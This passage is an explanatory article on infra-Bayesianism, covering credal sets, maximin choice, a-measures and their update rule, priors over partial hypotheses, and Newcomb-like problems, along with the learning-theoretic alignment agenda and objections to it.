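# Infra-Bayesianism: infradistributions, worst-case choice and learning without a true hypothesis

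## What problem is infra-Bayesianism meant to solve, and why do its authors connect it with AI alignment?

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief, choice and learning for agents whose hypotheses cannot include a full description of the world they act in. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician, and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, set it out in August 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend). An ordinary Bayesian agent holds a single probability distribution over the ways the world might be, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of distributions, assigns no probabilities to them, and picks the course of action with the best guaranteed result.

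### The Bayesian learner and its grain of truth

The setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, observes the result and receives a numerical reward. A Bayesian agent starts with a hypothesis class, the set of descriptions of the world it can consider. Each hypothesis gives the probability of every observation after every history of actions and observations. The agent's prior assigns each hypothesis a starting probability, and the agent then uses Bayes' rule to shift probability toward the hypotheses that best predicted its observations. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for every history. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected reward, averaged over its hypotheses.

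*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) explains that no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that treats all environments as possible. The usual theory therefore assumes realizability, which means that the true environment is in the class of environments the learner considers and that the prior gives it some probability above zero, a "grain of truth". Under this assumption, by a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, an agent that keeps to one policy will eventually predict the consequences of that policy about as well as if it had known the true environment from the start, though it may stay wrong about the consequences of other policies.

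When the assumption fails, the guarantee no longer holds, and the harm varies a good deal. Gelb gives the example of a learner that assumes a series of coin flips comes from one coin of unknown bias. After $s$ heads in $n$ flips, it gives the next head a probability of $(s+1)/(n+2)$. Suppose the flips strictly alternate. The estimate settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best that any single bias can do. Now suppose the runs double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails. At the end of each long run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that will not come up at all in the next run. It corrects itself slowly during that run, but then the run ends and it is wrong again for twice as long, so it never reaches even a decent approximation.

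More computing power does not make real environments realizable, because a learner can only use hypotheses it can compute, while the world contains the learner itself and other things at least as complex. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa, 2020) concludes that the realizable setting is usually only a toy model. Even AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, has this problem. Its prior covers every computable environment and favours those with short programs, but AIXI is itself uncomputable, so a world with a second AIXI in it falls outside that prior. Kosoy told the AI safety podcast AXRP in 2021 (quoted by Gelb) that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity, a false claim to which they assign probability one.

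Pathak, a computer scientist who later worked with Kosoy, questioned whether learning requires exact simulation and gave a small counterexample. A hidden function labels graphs with numbers, and the learner knows that the label is either the size of the largest clique (a set of points all joined to one another) or the size of the largest independent set (a set of points with no joins between them). Both are intractable to compute in general, but the learner can find out which one the function uses with a single query. For a graph of $n$ points with every pair joined, the answer is $n$ if the function measures cliques and 1 if it measures independent sets. A reply beneath Gelb's article accepts the example but calls it contrived. According to the reply, it seems wildly implausible that a hypothesis class people could write down and a machine could feasibly learn would also contain an exact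 description of the universe. That seems right, but it makes non-realizability a judgement about practice, which is a weaker claim than a theorem that no agent can learn about anything more complex than itself.

The problem is harder when the environment contains other agents. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) considers two players, Alice and Bob, who know the rules of their game but not each other's strategy. Each assumes that the other's strategy lies in some class $H$, and each wants low regret, which here means earning nearly as much as a player who knew the opponent's strategy in advance. But a strategy that does well against everything in $H$ may itself fall outside $H$. If Alice's strategy is in $H$, then Bob's is not, and Alice faces an opponent she had ruled out. The "grain of truth problem" is to find a natural class that includes strategies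 for learning to do well against all its members. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein offered a solution with reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the same device. Every agent must use the same oracle, and Kosoy (2023) objects in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that this amounts to assuming that someone coordinated the agents' designs.

Learning theorists usually respond to non-realizable settings with agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the best member of some fixed class. This approach has a rich theory for plain prediction, but Kosoy and Pathak consider its results poor for agents that act. In reinforcement learning, it usually requires an unmanageable amount of data. In bandit problems, which are repeated choices among options with unknown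 payoffs, regret grows with the square root of the number of policies in the class, which is too fast for the approach to work when the class is large.

### A bet that a Bayesian cannot refuse

The "Dutch-booking Bayesians" thought experiment uses bets to illustrate the difficulty. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss.) In Gelb's version, there are two yes-no questions, and each of the four combinations of answers has probability 1/4. Omega, an excellent predictor, chooses which question to ask Bob. Bob may bet yes, bet no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

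Bob is a Bayesian and assumes that his answer does not affect the facts. Whatever single distribution he holds over the answers and Omega's choice, once he hears the question, either "yes" or "no" must have a probability of at least 1/2, so he always expects to gain at least 5 cents by betting. But Omega foresees how he would answer each of the two questions. Bob would be right on both only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one that he will get wrong. His actual expected payoff is $\frac14(1.10) - \frac34(1) = -0.475$ dollars a round. To avoid this loss, he would have to believe that his answers alter the facts.

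Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, keeps every distribution that fits what she knows about the answers and assumes nothing about how Omega chooses. For any betting plan, her set includes a distribution in which Omega's choices make her lose on average. Declining yields zero under every distribution in the set, so she declines.

### Learning part of the world

Ingrid's approach generalises. An agent that cannot learn its whole environment may still learn some property of it. Diffractor and Vanessa give the example of a stream of bits in which "every other bit is a 0". The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions over infinite bit sequences that assign probability 1 to the even-numbered bits all being 0. The odd-numbered bits may come from a fair coin, or from a machine far more complex than the learner.

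The learner can bet one unit on each bit at even odds, or pass. On even-numbered bits it bets on 0 and is sure to win. On odd-numbered bits any definite guess could be wrong every time, so it passes. It earns one unit for every two bits, whatever produces the odd-numbered bits. The coin learner, which assumes a single unknown bias, would never find the pattern in the even-numbered bits.

Uncertainty of the sort that the learner has about the odd bits, to which it assigns no probabilities at all, is Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. The set that represents it is a credal set, which Kosoy and Pathak define as a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions. Closed means that the set includes its own limits. Convex means that it includes every weighted mixture of its members. To choose a policy $\pi$ given a credal set $C$, the agent solves

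$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in C}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{P}[\text{reward}],$$

where the expectation is the average reward of $\pi$ when the world follows $P$. This is the maximin rule. Convexity costs nothing under it, because the expected reward of a mixture always lies between those of its ingredients and can never be lower than the worst of them. Kosoy and Appel call the imagined adversary who picks the worst member Murphy. Murphy is a device for proving lower bounds, and an agent whose world is not in fact hostile will do better than the bound.

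Most of the ideas in the last paragraph predate infra-Bayesianism. The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the term "credal set", and the statistician Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets. The economic theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that maximin choice over a set of priors follows from a short list of axioms about preferences. Kosoy and Pathak also point to similar ideas in learning theory, including work on "partial concept classes", where a hypothesis may return "don't know" for some cases, and a framework by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David in which each hypothesis gives a set of acceptable labels.

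Kosoy and Appel's additions begin with updating. They wanted an agent that, after an observation, still prefers the action it would have chosen for that case beforehand, and they report that they could find no good rule of this kind for bare sets of environments. Their solution attaches extra data to each member of the set, including the reward already settled in branches of events that did not happen. Kosoy describes the resulting rule as equivalent to an earlier one by Gilboa and Schmeidler, expressed in different mathematical language. The more distinctive contribution is the connection with reinforcement learning. An infra-Bayesian learner has a class of partial hypotheses, does not know which of them holds, and tries to earn over time at least the reward that the true one guarantees.

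Infra-Bayesianism still assumes realizability, meaning that some hypothesis in the class is true of the world, but the hypothesis can be partial and need only be true of what it describes. This is why Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, call the assumption "much weaker and more realistic". If no partial hypothesis in the class is true, the learner faces the same problem as the coin learner with the doubling runs.

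### From incomplete models to CORAL

Before infra-Bayesianism had its name, Kosoy's paper "Forecasting Using Incomplete Models", which the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* dates to 2017, treated a hypothesis as a closed convex set of distributions, though only for a forecaster who observes a sequence and cannot affect it. Appel planned to gather Kosoy's scattered posts into one short article. The details did not work out, Kosoy then found a more general structure that included the earlier ideas as special cases, and the article grew into five months of work. Kosoy and Appel credit almost all the ideas and theorems to Kosoy, and the writing and the fleshing-out of the proofs to Appel.

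The 2020 posts are hard to read, and a notice at the top of the first now directs newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) instead, because the posts' notation is obsolete and the authors did not write with teaching in mind. Gelb's work goes from the motivation through ordinary reinforcement learning to credal sets, and ends with Newcomb-like problems, in which the world predicts the agent's choice. Gelb began it on commission from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and continued it at CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, which is Kosoy's research group. ARIA, a British government agency for speculative research, and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving have paid for work at CORAL. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked donors for money to hire a third researcher, but the appeal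 raised nothing. The group's recent papers mostly use "robust" where the earlier ones used "infra-Bayesian" or "imprecise".

### The learning-theoretic agenda

CORAL's wider programme, which Kosoy calls the learning-theoretic agenda, aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. With such a theory, researchers could prove that a given AI design is aligned, or at least form well-supported conjectures about it. Kosoy compares this with cryptography, where a security proof reduces a long chain of doubtful steps to a few stated assumptions that people can check, though it does not protect a user who chooses a birthday as a password. On this view, experiments alone cannot show whether a result will carry over to larger systems or new architectures. A theory may also sharpen intuition even when nobody calculates with it, as the concepts of heat and entropy help engineers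 think about engines.

Kosoy's broadest argument is that every basic question about agency matters for alignment. If nobody understands some aspect of intelligent agency, an AI either lacks it or has it for reasons its builders cannot explain. In the first case the AI is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs, and in the second it is probably unaligned, since only a small fraction of possible AIs are aligned. The argument depends heavily on the first case, which assumes that the purpose of an aligned AI is to guard against unaligned ones and that lacking any one faculty would probably make it unfit to do so. A reader who expects narrower or more closely supervised systems to provide useful safety has no reason to accept those assumptions.

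The agenda starts from the problems with AIXI. AIXI needs unlimited computation, and its goals concern only its own observations, whereas people also care about things they will never see. It is also not guaranteed to do well in any particular world, partly because some mistakes are irreversible and partly because of non-realizability. Kosoy lists three approaches to non-realizability: infra-Bayesianism, agnostic reinforcement learning, and the study of how well priors that favour simple hypotheses can do when all the hypotheses are false. Kosoy complains that people often conflate the agenda with infra-Bayesianism, but claims that the theory has two results the other approaches do not seem able to reproduce. These are its treatment of Newcomb-like problems and infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension in which the agent reasons about the universe without assuming a privileged position in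 it. Kosoy has used this extension to propose an alignment method, Physicalist Superimitation, in which an AI would learn a user's values and act on them.

### Ideal agents and real ones

All of this assumes that theorems about ideal agents are relevant to the machines people build. David Matolcsi, who had spent three months studying the theory during a fellowship under Kosoy, argued in February 2023 that they probably are not. He accepts that a theorem about an ideal method can be evidence about systems that approximate it. The chess program AlphaZero and the champion Garry Kasparov both approximate minimax, a perfect but impractically slow method of playing chess, so a proof that minimax avoids some opening trap is decent evidence that they do too. But he doubts that the first AIs able to defeat humanity will be close enough to the ideal for such theorems to help. He suggests they might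 be about as capable as Napoleon and the physicist Edward Teller together, with an immense capacity to copy themselves. Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind on new evidence, but Matolcsi argues that understanding the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian maximisation would not have helped the British generals predict him, or his schoolteacher bring him up as a peaceful citizen. He expects early powerful AI to be a similar collection of heuristics, but stranger.

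In reply, according to Matolcsi, Kosoy guesses that real systems will be approximations of infra-Bayesian agents and that it will be useful to study them as such. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, published two months after the objection, does not address the Napoleon comparison, but it conjectures that deep learning algorithms such as transformers may already be learning with roughly the kind of prior the theory needs, one that is rich enough for the real world and practical to compute. If so, that would partly answer the objection, because real systems would be much closer to the theory's ideal agents than Matolcsi thinks. Kosoy gives this line of work low priority, however, because academics already pursue it and because breakthroughs there could speed up AI capabilities.

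Kosoy and Pathak (2026) connect infra-Bayesianism with alignment through learning. They picture a world of many agents, some of them AIs acting for groups of users, in which each agent has only partial information about the others' goals and behaviour. Serving the users is then a learning problem, and it is non-realizable because so many agents have similar power. In a post also titled *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Pathak (2026) adds that unless development of superintelligent AI stops, people must either make present methods safe or invent a new method with safety built in. Either way, the systems will be very capable learners, because nobody can write down the laws of the universe or all human aims for a machine to follow. On this view, alignment needs learning algorithms that are provably efficient and still work when the agent is part of its own environment.

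This is a good argument for wanting such algorithms, but a weaker answer to Matolcsi's objection. Matolcsi had considered the plan of building the first transformative AI on principles that people understand, and objected that opaque training methods would produce one sooner. A proof about a purpose-built learner does not carry over to a neural network trained another way, unless the two turn out to be alike. In the 2023 article, Kosoy is "fairly optimistic" that the agenda leads to a solution, but finds it much harder to say whether the solution will arrive in time.

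## How does an infra-Bayesian agent represent its beliefs, update them and choose?

### A coin game with two possible rules

Kosoy and Appel motivate their definition of belief with a small game. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. The game follows one of two rules, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which. Under COPY, the agent earns 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 for naming the other. Under REVERSE HEADS, if the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads", and if the coin shows tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says.

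A policy gives an answer for each side of the coin, so there are four.

| Answer on heads | Answer on tails | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tails | tails | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| heads | tails | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| heads | heads | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| tails | heads | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The maximin policy is to say "tails" every time. Murphy chooses the rule here but has no control over the coin, so the last column shows the lowest expected reward. The worst single outcome is 0 for all four policies, and an agent that looked only at outcomes could not choose between them. (An agent with a trustworthy coin of its own could guarantee 0.625 by saying "heads" a quarter of the time when it sees heads. Kosoy and Appel consider only deterministic policies, because a source of random numbers is part of the world and may be biased or open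 to someone else's inspection.)

Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent updates in the obvious way, by conditioning each rule separately on that observation. Both rules gave heads a probability of 1/2, so the agent learns nothing about which one is true. Saying "heads" would earn 1 under COPY and 0 under REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" would earn 0 and 1. The worst case is 0 for either answer, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails", even though "tails" was the better plan before the coin landed, by 0.5 to 0.25.

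This indifference becomes a reversal if REVERSE HEADS pays 0.1, instead of nothing, for saying "heads" on heads. The best plan is still to say "tails" every time, since answering "heads" on heads would now guarantee only 0.3. But after separate updating, "heads" guarantees 0.1 and "tails" guarantees 0, so the agent abandons its plan as soon as it sees the coin. Kosoy and Appel require that this never happen, a condition called dynamic consistency. Kosoy told AXRP that an agent with a bare convex set of distributions can still avoid the problem by fixing its whole policy in advance and following it.

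Separate conditioning is still a natural rule. *Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2009) gives seven postulates that only this rule satisfies. Dropping the last postulate allows exactly one other rule, "constraining", which keeps only the distributions that gave the observation probability 1. In the coin game, it would keep none. Both rules use only the set and the observation, but an update must also take rewards into account to restore the agent's preference in the coin game.

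The missing information is what the agent would have earned had the coin landed tails. It planned to say "tails" in that case, which contributes 0.5 to its expected reward under COPY (a probability of 1/2 times a reward of 1) and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. When these amounts are included, saying "heads" after the coin lands heads is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 under COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 under COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 under REVERSE HEADS. The guarantees are therefore 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", as they were before the flip.

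### From distributions to a-measures

The calculation used two numbers that a probability distribution does not include. One is the weight that each rule gave to the observed branch. Both weights were 1/2 in the coin game, but suppose one distribution gave an observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. An agent that conditions both, then returns to complete ignorance about which is right, discards a fifty-fold difference in how well they predicted the observation. It should therefore leave the measures at their reduced sizes, 0.5 and 0.01, instead of rescaling them to 1.

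Using the reduced sizes alone would cause a problem, however. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the second measure can now yield at most 0.01, so it will nearly always be the worst case, and the distribution that predicted badly will largely determine the agent's choice. The second number corrects this by adding back the value from the other 99% of that distribution.

An a-measure, short for "affine measure", is a pair $(m,b)$. The first part is a non-negative measure $m=\lambda\mu$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over outcomes and $\lambda\ge 0$ is its scale. The second is a number $b\ge 0$, which records value already settled elsewhere. If $f$ gives the reward for each outcome, the value of the pair is

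$$m(f)+b=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b .$$

For a set $H$ of such pairs, the agent uses the lower expectation

$$\mathbb{E}_H(f)=\inf_{(m,b)\in H}\big(m(f)+b\big),$$

where the infimum is the minimum, or the limit that the values approach if none of them attains it. The agent's policy determines $f$, and the agent picks the policy with the highest $\mathbb{E}_H(f)$. (When the world reacts to the policy, the set changes with it as well, and Kosoy and Appel use "belief functions" to describe this.)

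Many different sets give the same lower expectation for every $f$, and Kosoy and Appel wanted each hypothesis to have one standard form. They get it by using negative measures to add every point that could never be the worst case. For example, an a-measure with all its mass on one outcome $x$, a scale of 1 and $b=0$ has the value $f(x)$. A second a-measure on $x$ with scale 0.7 and $b=0.3$ has the value $0.7f(x)+0.3$, which is never lower as long as rewards do not exceed 1. The second point is therefore redundant, but adding an a-measure to the first cannot produce it, because the difference between them is a mass of −0.3 on $x$ together with $b=0.3$.

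An sa-measure ("signed affine measure") is a pair of this more general kind. Its measure may be negative in places, but $b$ must be at least as large as the total negative mass, so the pair's value is never below zero for rewards between 0 and 1. An infradistribution is a set $H$ of sa-measures that meets the following conditions.

- It is nonempty, closed and convex, like a credal set.
- It is upper-complete, which means that a member plus any sa-measure is also a member.
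- Its minimal points are a-measures. A minimal point is a member that does not equal some other member plus a nonzero sa-measure. These points alone determine every lower expectation, and if they had negative parts, rescaling after an update could fail.
- Its lower expectation is uniformly continuous, so a small enough change in the rewards makes only a small change in the guaranteed value. A stricter version puts an upper limit on $\lambda$ across the minimal points.
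- It is normalised: $\mathbb{E}_H(0)=0$ and $\mathbb{E}_H(1)=1$. A reward of 0 everywhere is worth 0, and a reward of 1 everywhere is worth 1.

Any two different infradistributions assign different values to at least one $f$. The negative measures are only a formal convenience, since no minimal point contains any. When Kosoy and Appel later extended the theory to all bounded reward functions, they needed only a-measures, because the redundancy in the example disappears once $f(x)$ can exceed 1.

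A credal set is the simplest case. Each of its minimal points has a scale of 1 and $b=0$. Kosoy and Appel call such infradistributions "crisp".

### The same belief as a rule for valuing bets

An infradistribution can also take the form of a function $h$ that assigns a value to each reward function, with $h(f)=\mathbb{E}_H(f)$. Kosoy and Appel prove that $h$ is then uniformly continuous and normalised, and has two further properties. It is monotone, so raising rewards never lowers the value. It is also concave, so for any $p$ between 0 and 1,

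$$h(pf+(1-p)f')\ \ge\ p\,h(f)+(1-p)\,h(f').$$

Conversely, every function with these properties comes from exactly one infradistribution, and the Legendre–Fenchel transform, a standard construction in convex analysis, recovers the set. Ordinary probability distributions are the case in which $h$ is linear, so the inequality is always an equality.

Concavity means that hedging can raise the guaranteed value. Suppose an agent knows nothing about which of two outcomes will occur. A bet that pays 1 on the first outcome has a guaranteed value of 0, and so does a bet that pays 1 on the second. Holding half of each bet pays 0.5 for certain. A Bayesian would value this combination at the average of its values for the two bets, whatever probabilities it held.

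The duality helps with proofs, because it is often easier to define an operation on functions and then look for the matching operation on sets. It also makes an infradistribution harder to interpret. A credal set represents the belief that the true distribution is one of its members, but a set of pairs with various scales and offsets has no such simple interpretation, and any monotone concave attitude to risk could be redescribed as a belief of this sort. Kosoy responds by treating the general case as a fuzzy property of the world, with a guarantee that depends on which distribution is true.

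A later post, *formalizing newcombian problems with fuzzy infra bayesianism*, makes this precise for one family of beliefs. It uses losses, which the agent minimises, and the prefix "supra-" in place of "infra-". A "contribution" is a measure with a total mass of at most 1. A "supracontribution" is a closed, convex set of contributions that includes zero and every contribution smaller than one of its members. Expected loss is the maximum over the set. Missing mass incurs no loss, so it has the same function as $b$ has for rewards. The degree to which a distribution belongs to the set is the largest number $p$ for which $p$ times the distribution is a member.

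### The update rule

Let $L$ equal 1 on the outcomes that fit an observation and 0 on the rest. ($L$ can also take values in between, as the probability that each outcome would have produced the observation.) Let $g$ be the reward that the agent's policy earns on the outcomes that the observation has ruled out. The raw update cuts the measure down to the observed branch and moves the value of the other branches into the offset:

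$$(m,b)\ \mapsto\ \big(mL,\ \ b+m((1-L)g)\big).$$

The agent then renormalises. It subtracts the largest amount that leaves every offset non-negative, which is $\mathbb{E}_H((1-L)g)$, and divides both parts by

$$P=\mathbb{E}_H\big(L+(1-L)g\big)-\mathbb{E}_H\big((1-L)g\big).$$

In the coin game, an outcome consists of a rule and a side of the coin. The raw update on heads leaves COPY with mass 0.5 and offset 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS with mass 0.5 and offset 0.25. If the agent earned nothing on heads, its guarantee would be the smaller offset, 0.25. If it earned 1 on heads under either rule, its guarantee would be the smaller of 1 and 0.75. So $P=0.75-0.25=0.5$. After subtracting 0.25 from each offset and then dividing the masses and offsets by 0.5, COPY has mass 1 and offset 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS has mass 1 and offset 0. Saying "tails" now guarantees 0.5, and saying "heads" guarantees 0. The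 agent began with a credal set, but its updated belief is not one because COPY has a positive offset, so the theory needs objects more general than credal sets.

In terms of $h$, the updated value of a reward function $f$ on the observed branch is

$$\frac{h\big(Lf+(1-L)g\big)-h\big((1-L)g\big)}{P}.$$

The first term is the value, before the observation, of earning $f$ if it occurs and $g$ otherwise. The rest of the formula shifts and rescales that value by amounts that do not depend on $f$, so when $P$ is positive, the agent ranks its options as it did before the observation. This property is called dynamic consistency. For a single probability distribution $\mu$, the contributions of the two branches add, so $g$ cancels and the formula becomes $\mu(Lf)/\mu(L)$, the conditional expectation given by Bayes' rule.

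With more than one distribution, $g$ does not cancel, and it can change the decision. Suppose the agent had foolishly committed to saying "heads" on tails. If it then saw heads, the unseen tails branch would contribute 0 under COPY and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" would guarantee 0.25 (before renormalising) and saying "tails" would guarantee 0, so the agent should say "heads". An infra-Bayesian therefore has to keep track of what it would have done in circumstances that did not arise, which a Bayesian can forget.

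In small problems, the set of beliefs is easier to store and update than it looks. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) wrote the first software implementation. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, they point out that the raw update is linear, so it creates no new corners in the set. Their program stores only the minimal points that are not mixtures of others, just as a polygon can be stored as a list of its corners.

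Someone who has just seen heads may ask why the tails branch should matter, or why the earlier self should have any authority. Kosoy replies that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, since a prior is subjective and nothing forces today's beliefs to follow from yesterday's. An agent would impose dynamic consistency on its successors if it could. Dynamic consistency also suits the design of learning algorithms, because researchers measure a learner's performance from the standpoint of its prior. Kosoy allows an exception when the earlier self has reason to trust the later one's reasoning more than its own. This defends the rule well as a requirement on a machine that someone is designing, but it does less to persuade a person who rejects the plan after seeing the coin.

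The update fails when $P=0$. For a Bayesian, this happens only if the observation had probability zero, but for an infra-Bayesian agent it can happen even if one distribution in the set gave the observation probability 1. It happens whenever Murphy can hold the agent to the same value whatever it earns on the observed branch. Suppose a credal set contains one distribution that gives the observation probability 1 and another that gives it probability 0, and the agent earns nothing if the observation does not occur. Murphy picks the second distribution, so the guarantee is 0 whatever the agent would do on seeing the observation, and after seeing it the agent has no basis in its belief for preferring any action.

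### A prior over hypotheses

A single infradistribution is usually one hypothesis among many. On AXRP, Kosoy described the arrangement as Bayesian in form: the agent has a prior over hypotheses, but each hypothesis is a convex set of distributions. If hypothesis $H_i$ has prior probability $\zeta_i$, the value of a reward function is

$$\sum_i \zeta_i\,\mathbb{E}_{H_i}(f).$$

Murphy can choose any point within each hypothesis but cannot change the prior probabilities. Aryal and colleagues call this a classical mixture and contrast it with a Knightian mixture, which pools the members of the hypotheses without weights and takes the worst. In the coin game, an agent with a Knightian mixture of COPY and REVERSE HEADS always says "tails". With a classical mixture that gives each rule a probability of 1/2, always saying "tails" and always naming the side shown are both worth 0.625. If COPY is even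 slightly more probable, naming the side shown is better.

Kosoy and Appel prove that updating a classical mixture works much like Bayes' rule. The agent updates each hypothesis separately and then reweights them:

$$\text{new weight of } H_i=\frac{\zeta_i P_i}{\sum_j \zeta_j P_j},$$

where $P_i$ is the quantity $P$ computed for $H_i$. For an ordinary distribution, $P_i$ is just the probability of the observation. In general it measures how much is at stake on the observed branch, namely the gap between the guarantees with the best and the worst possible rewards there. A hypothesis can therefore lose weight because it made the observation unlikely, or because under it the agent's choices no longer matter. In the second case with $P_i=0$, it drops out altogether. The whole update fails only if every hypothesis with positive prior probability drops out, so a broad prior protects the agent from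 the failure described above.

Dropping such a hypothesis does not affect decisions, because the hypothesis would add the same amount to the value of every option. But it means that the weights do not measure how confident the agent should be that a hypothesis is true. A hypothesis that describes a hopeless situation could end up with no weight even when the evidence for it is strong.

### Is it paranoid to plan for the worst?

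The most common objection is that worst cases can be arbitrarily far from typical ones. A person could have a stroke in the next few seconds, but it isn't sensible to choose a policy by how well it would do in that event. And if the truth may lie outside all the agent's hypotheses, the agent knows the real worst case no better than it knows the average.

Kosoy replies that the agent applies maximin only within each hypothesis. One of its hypotheses may put a low upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and if that hypothesis is true, the agent can learn it and plan accordingly. The agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. It can learn about opportunities in the same way. In the stream where every even-numbered bit is 0, one hypothesis may leave the odd-numbered bits entirely to Murphy, while under another they are partly predictable. An agent that gives weight to both hypotheses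 can occasionally bet on the odd-numbered bits and stop if it keeps losing.

In a harder test, a gambler gives a probability of 95% to an ordinary game and 5% to the hypothesis that anything at all may happen, including a fatal meteor strike. If the guaranteed value under the meteor hypothesis is 0 whatever the gambler does, that hypothesis has no effect on the choice. But some actions may be worth more than others even on a last day. Suppose playing is worth 0.8 in the ordinary world and 0 under the meteor hypothesis, while a day of goodbyes is worth 0.2 and 0.1. Under the prior, playing is worth 0.76 and the goodbyes 0.195, so the gambler plays. A phone call home that loses 0.001 in the ordinary world and gains 0.05 under the meteor hypothesis is still worth making. With a Knightian mixture of the same two hypotheses, the guaranteed values are 0 for playing and 0.1 for the goodbyes, so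 the gambler chooses the goodbyes.

So the theory does not by itself make an agent paranoid, but an agent with an unsuitable prior can still act that way. For example, if an agent takes seriously a hypothesis in which a hidden enemy can do more harm the more energy is available, it has a reason to burn energy so that the enemy cannot use it. It does so if the gain under that hypothesis, multiplied by its prior probability, exceeds the loss in the ordinary world, multiplied by that world's prior probability. The prior might also contain many hypotheses of the form "disaster follows unless you perform this exact sequence of actions", each with a different sequence. If nothing else is at stake, the agent performs the sequence whose hypothesis has the highest prior probability. AIXI has the same weakness, and maximin does not remove it.

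Replacing maximin with another rule for choosing within each hypothesis would not obviously help. Kosoy argues that maximin lets a learner secure what the true hypothesis guarantees, while planning for the best case offers nothing comparable. Minimax regret, which compares each choice with the best one in hindsight, reduces to maximin if the hypotheses are allowed to depend on the agent's reward function.

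The designer also has to decide which uncertainties to put in the prior and which to leave to Murphy. This decision can determine what the agent does, as the gambler's two verdicts show. Kosoy suggests starting with a prior that favours simple but intractable descriptions of the world, then replacing each description with a partial one that the agent can compute with. That supplies the weights but doesn't determine how much to leave to Murphy, because the same world has many partial descriptions that allow Murphy different amounts of freedom.

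## What does the agent do when the world predicts its choices?

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box holding 1 unit of money and an opaque box holding either 10 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent arrives, Omega, here a perfect predictor, puts 10 in the opaque box if it predicts one-boxing and otherwise leaves it empty. One-boxers therefore leave with 10 and two-boxers with 1. But the contents are already fixed when the agent chooses, and taking both boxes yields 1 more whether the opaque box is full or empty.

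Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing because it evaluates an action only by what the action causes. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, which is one-boxing.

Reinforcement learning has no obvious way to represent Omega, the predictor in Newcomb's problem. An ordinary environment depends only on the history so far, whereas Omega responds to the agent's policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. In Newcomb's problem itself, a modeller can get around this by pretending that the money appears after the choice, so that one-boxing pays 10 and two-boxing pays 1. Kosoy points out that an ordinary reinforcement learner succeeds at the repeated game.

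A learner that credits rewards only to the actions before them fails in repeated counterfactual mugging. In each round, Omega flips a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$100. On tails, it gives the agent \$10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The reward after tails therefore depends on an action the agent did not take in that round. The learner learns that paying costs \$100 and brings nothing, so it stops paying.

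### Beliefs that depend on the policy

Kosoy and Appel's solution, in *belief functions and decision theory*, is to let the agent's belief vary with its policy. A belief function $\Theta$ assigns to each policy $\pi$ a set $\Theta(\pi)$ of a-measures over histories. If $U$ is the total reward of a history, the agent solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\Theta(\pi)}(U).$$

An ordinary environment is the special case in which every policy gets a single probability distribution, and all these distributions come from the same rule for producing observations. For Newcomb's problem, $\Theta$ can assign "takes one box, gets 10" to the one-boxing policy and "takes both, gets 1" to the two-boxing policy, so the agent takes one box.

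Kosoy and Appel prove that such an agent follows a maximin version of updateless decision theory, which picks the policy that looks best before any observation and then follows it. If the agent is certain how the world responds to its policy, the maximin version agrees exactly with the ordinary one. The theorem requires that changes to the policy in the very distant future have little effect on the present. For example, it covers an Omega that fills the box only for agents that will one-box in the next 100 rounds, but not one that demands one-boxing in every round forever.

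This general form drops the assumption that the agent is in one of several fixed environments, each of which reacts only to what the agent actually does. Appel wants to keep that assumption where possible, because there is a much better chance of finding a practical algorithm for the more restricted problems.

### The Nirvana trick

The Nirvana trick replaces an environment that depends on the agent's policy with a set of environments that don't. The set contains one copy of the original environment for each policy Omega could predict, with that prediction fixed. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which copy it is in. If it ever acts against the prediction in its copy, it receives "Nirvana", a special observation that ends the history with infinite reward.

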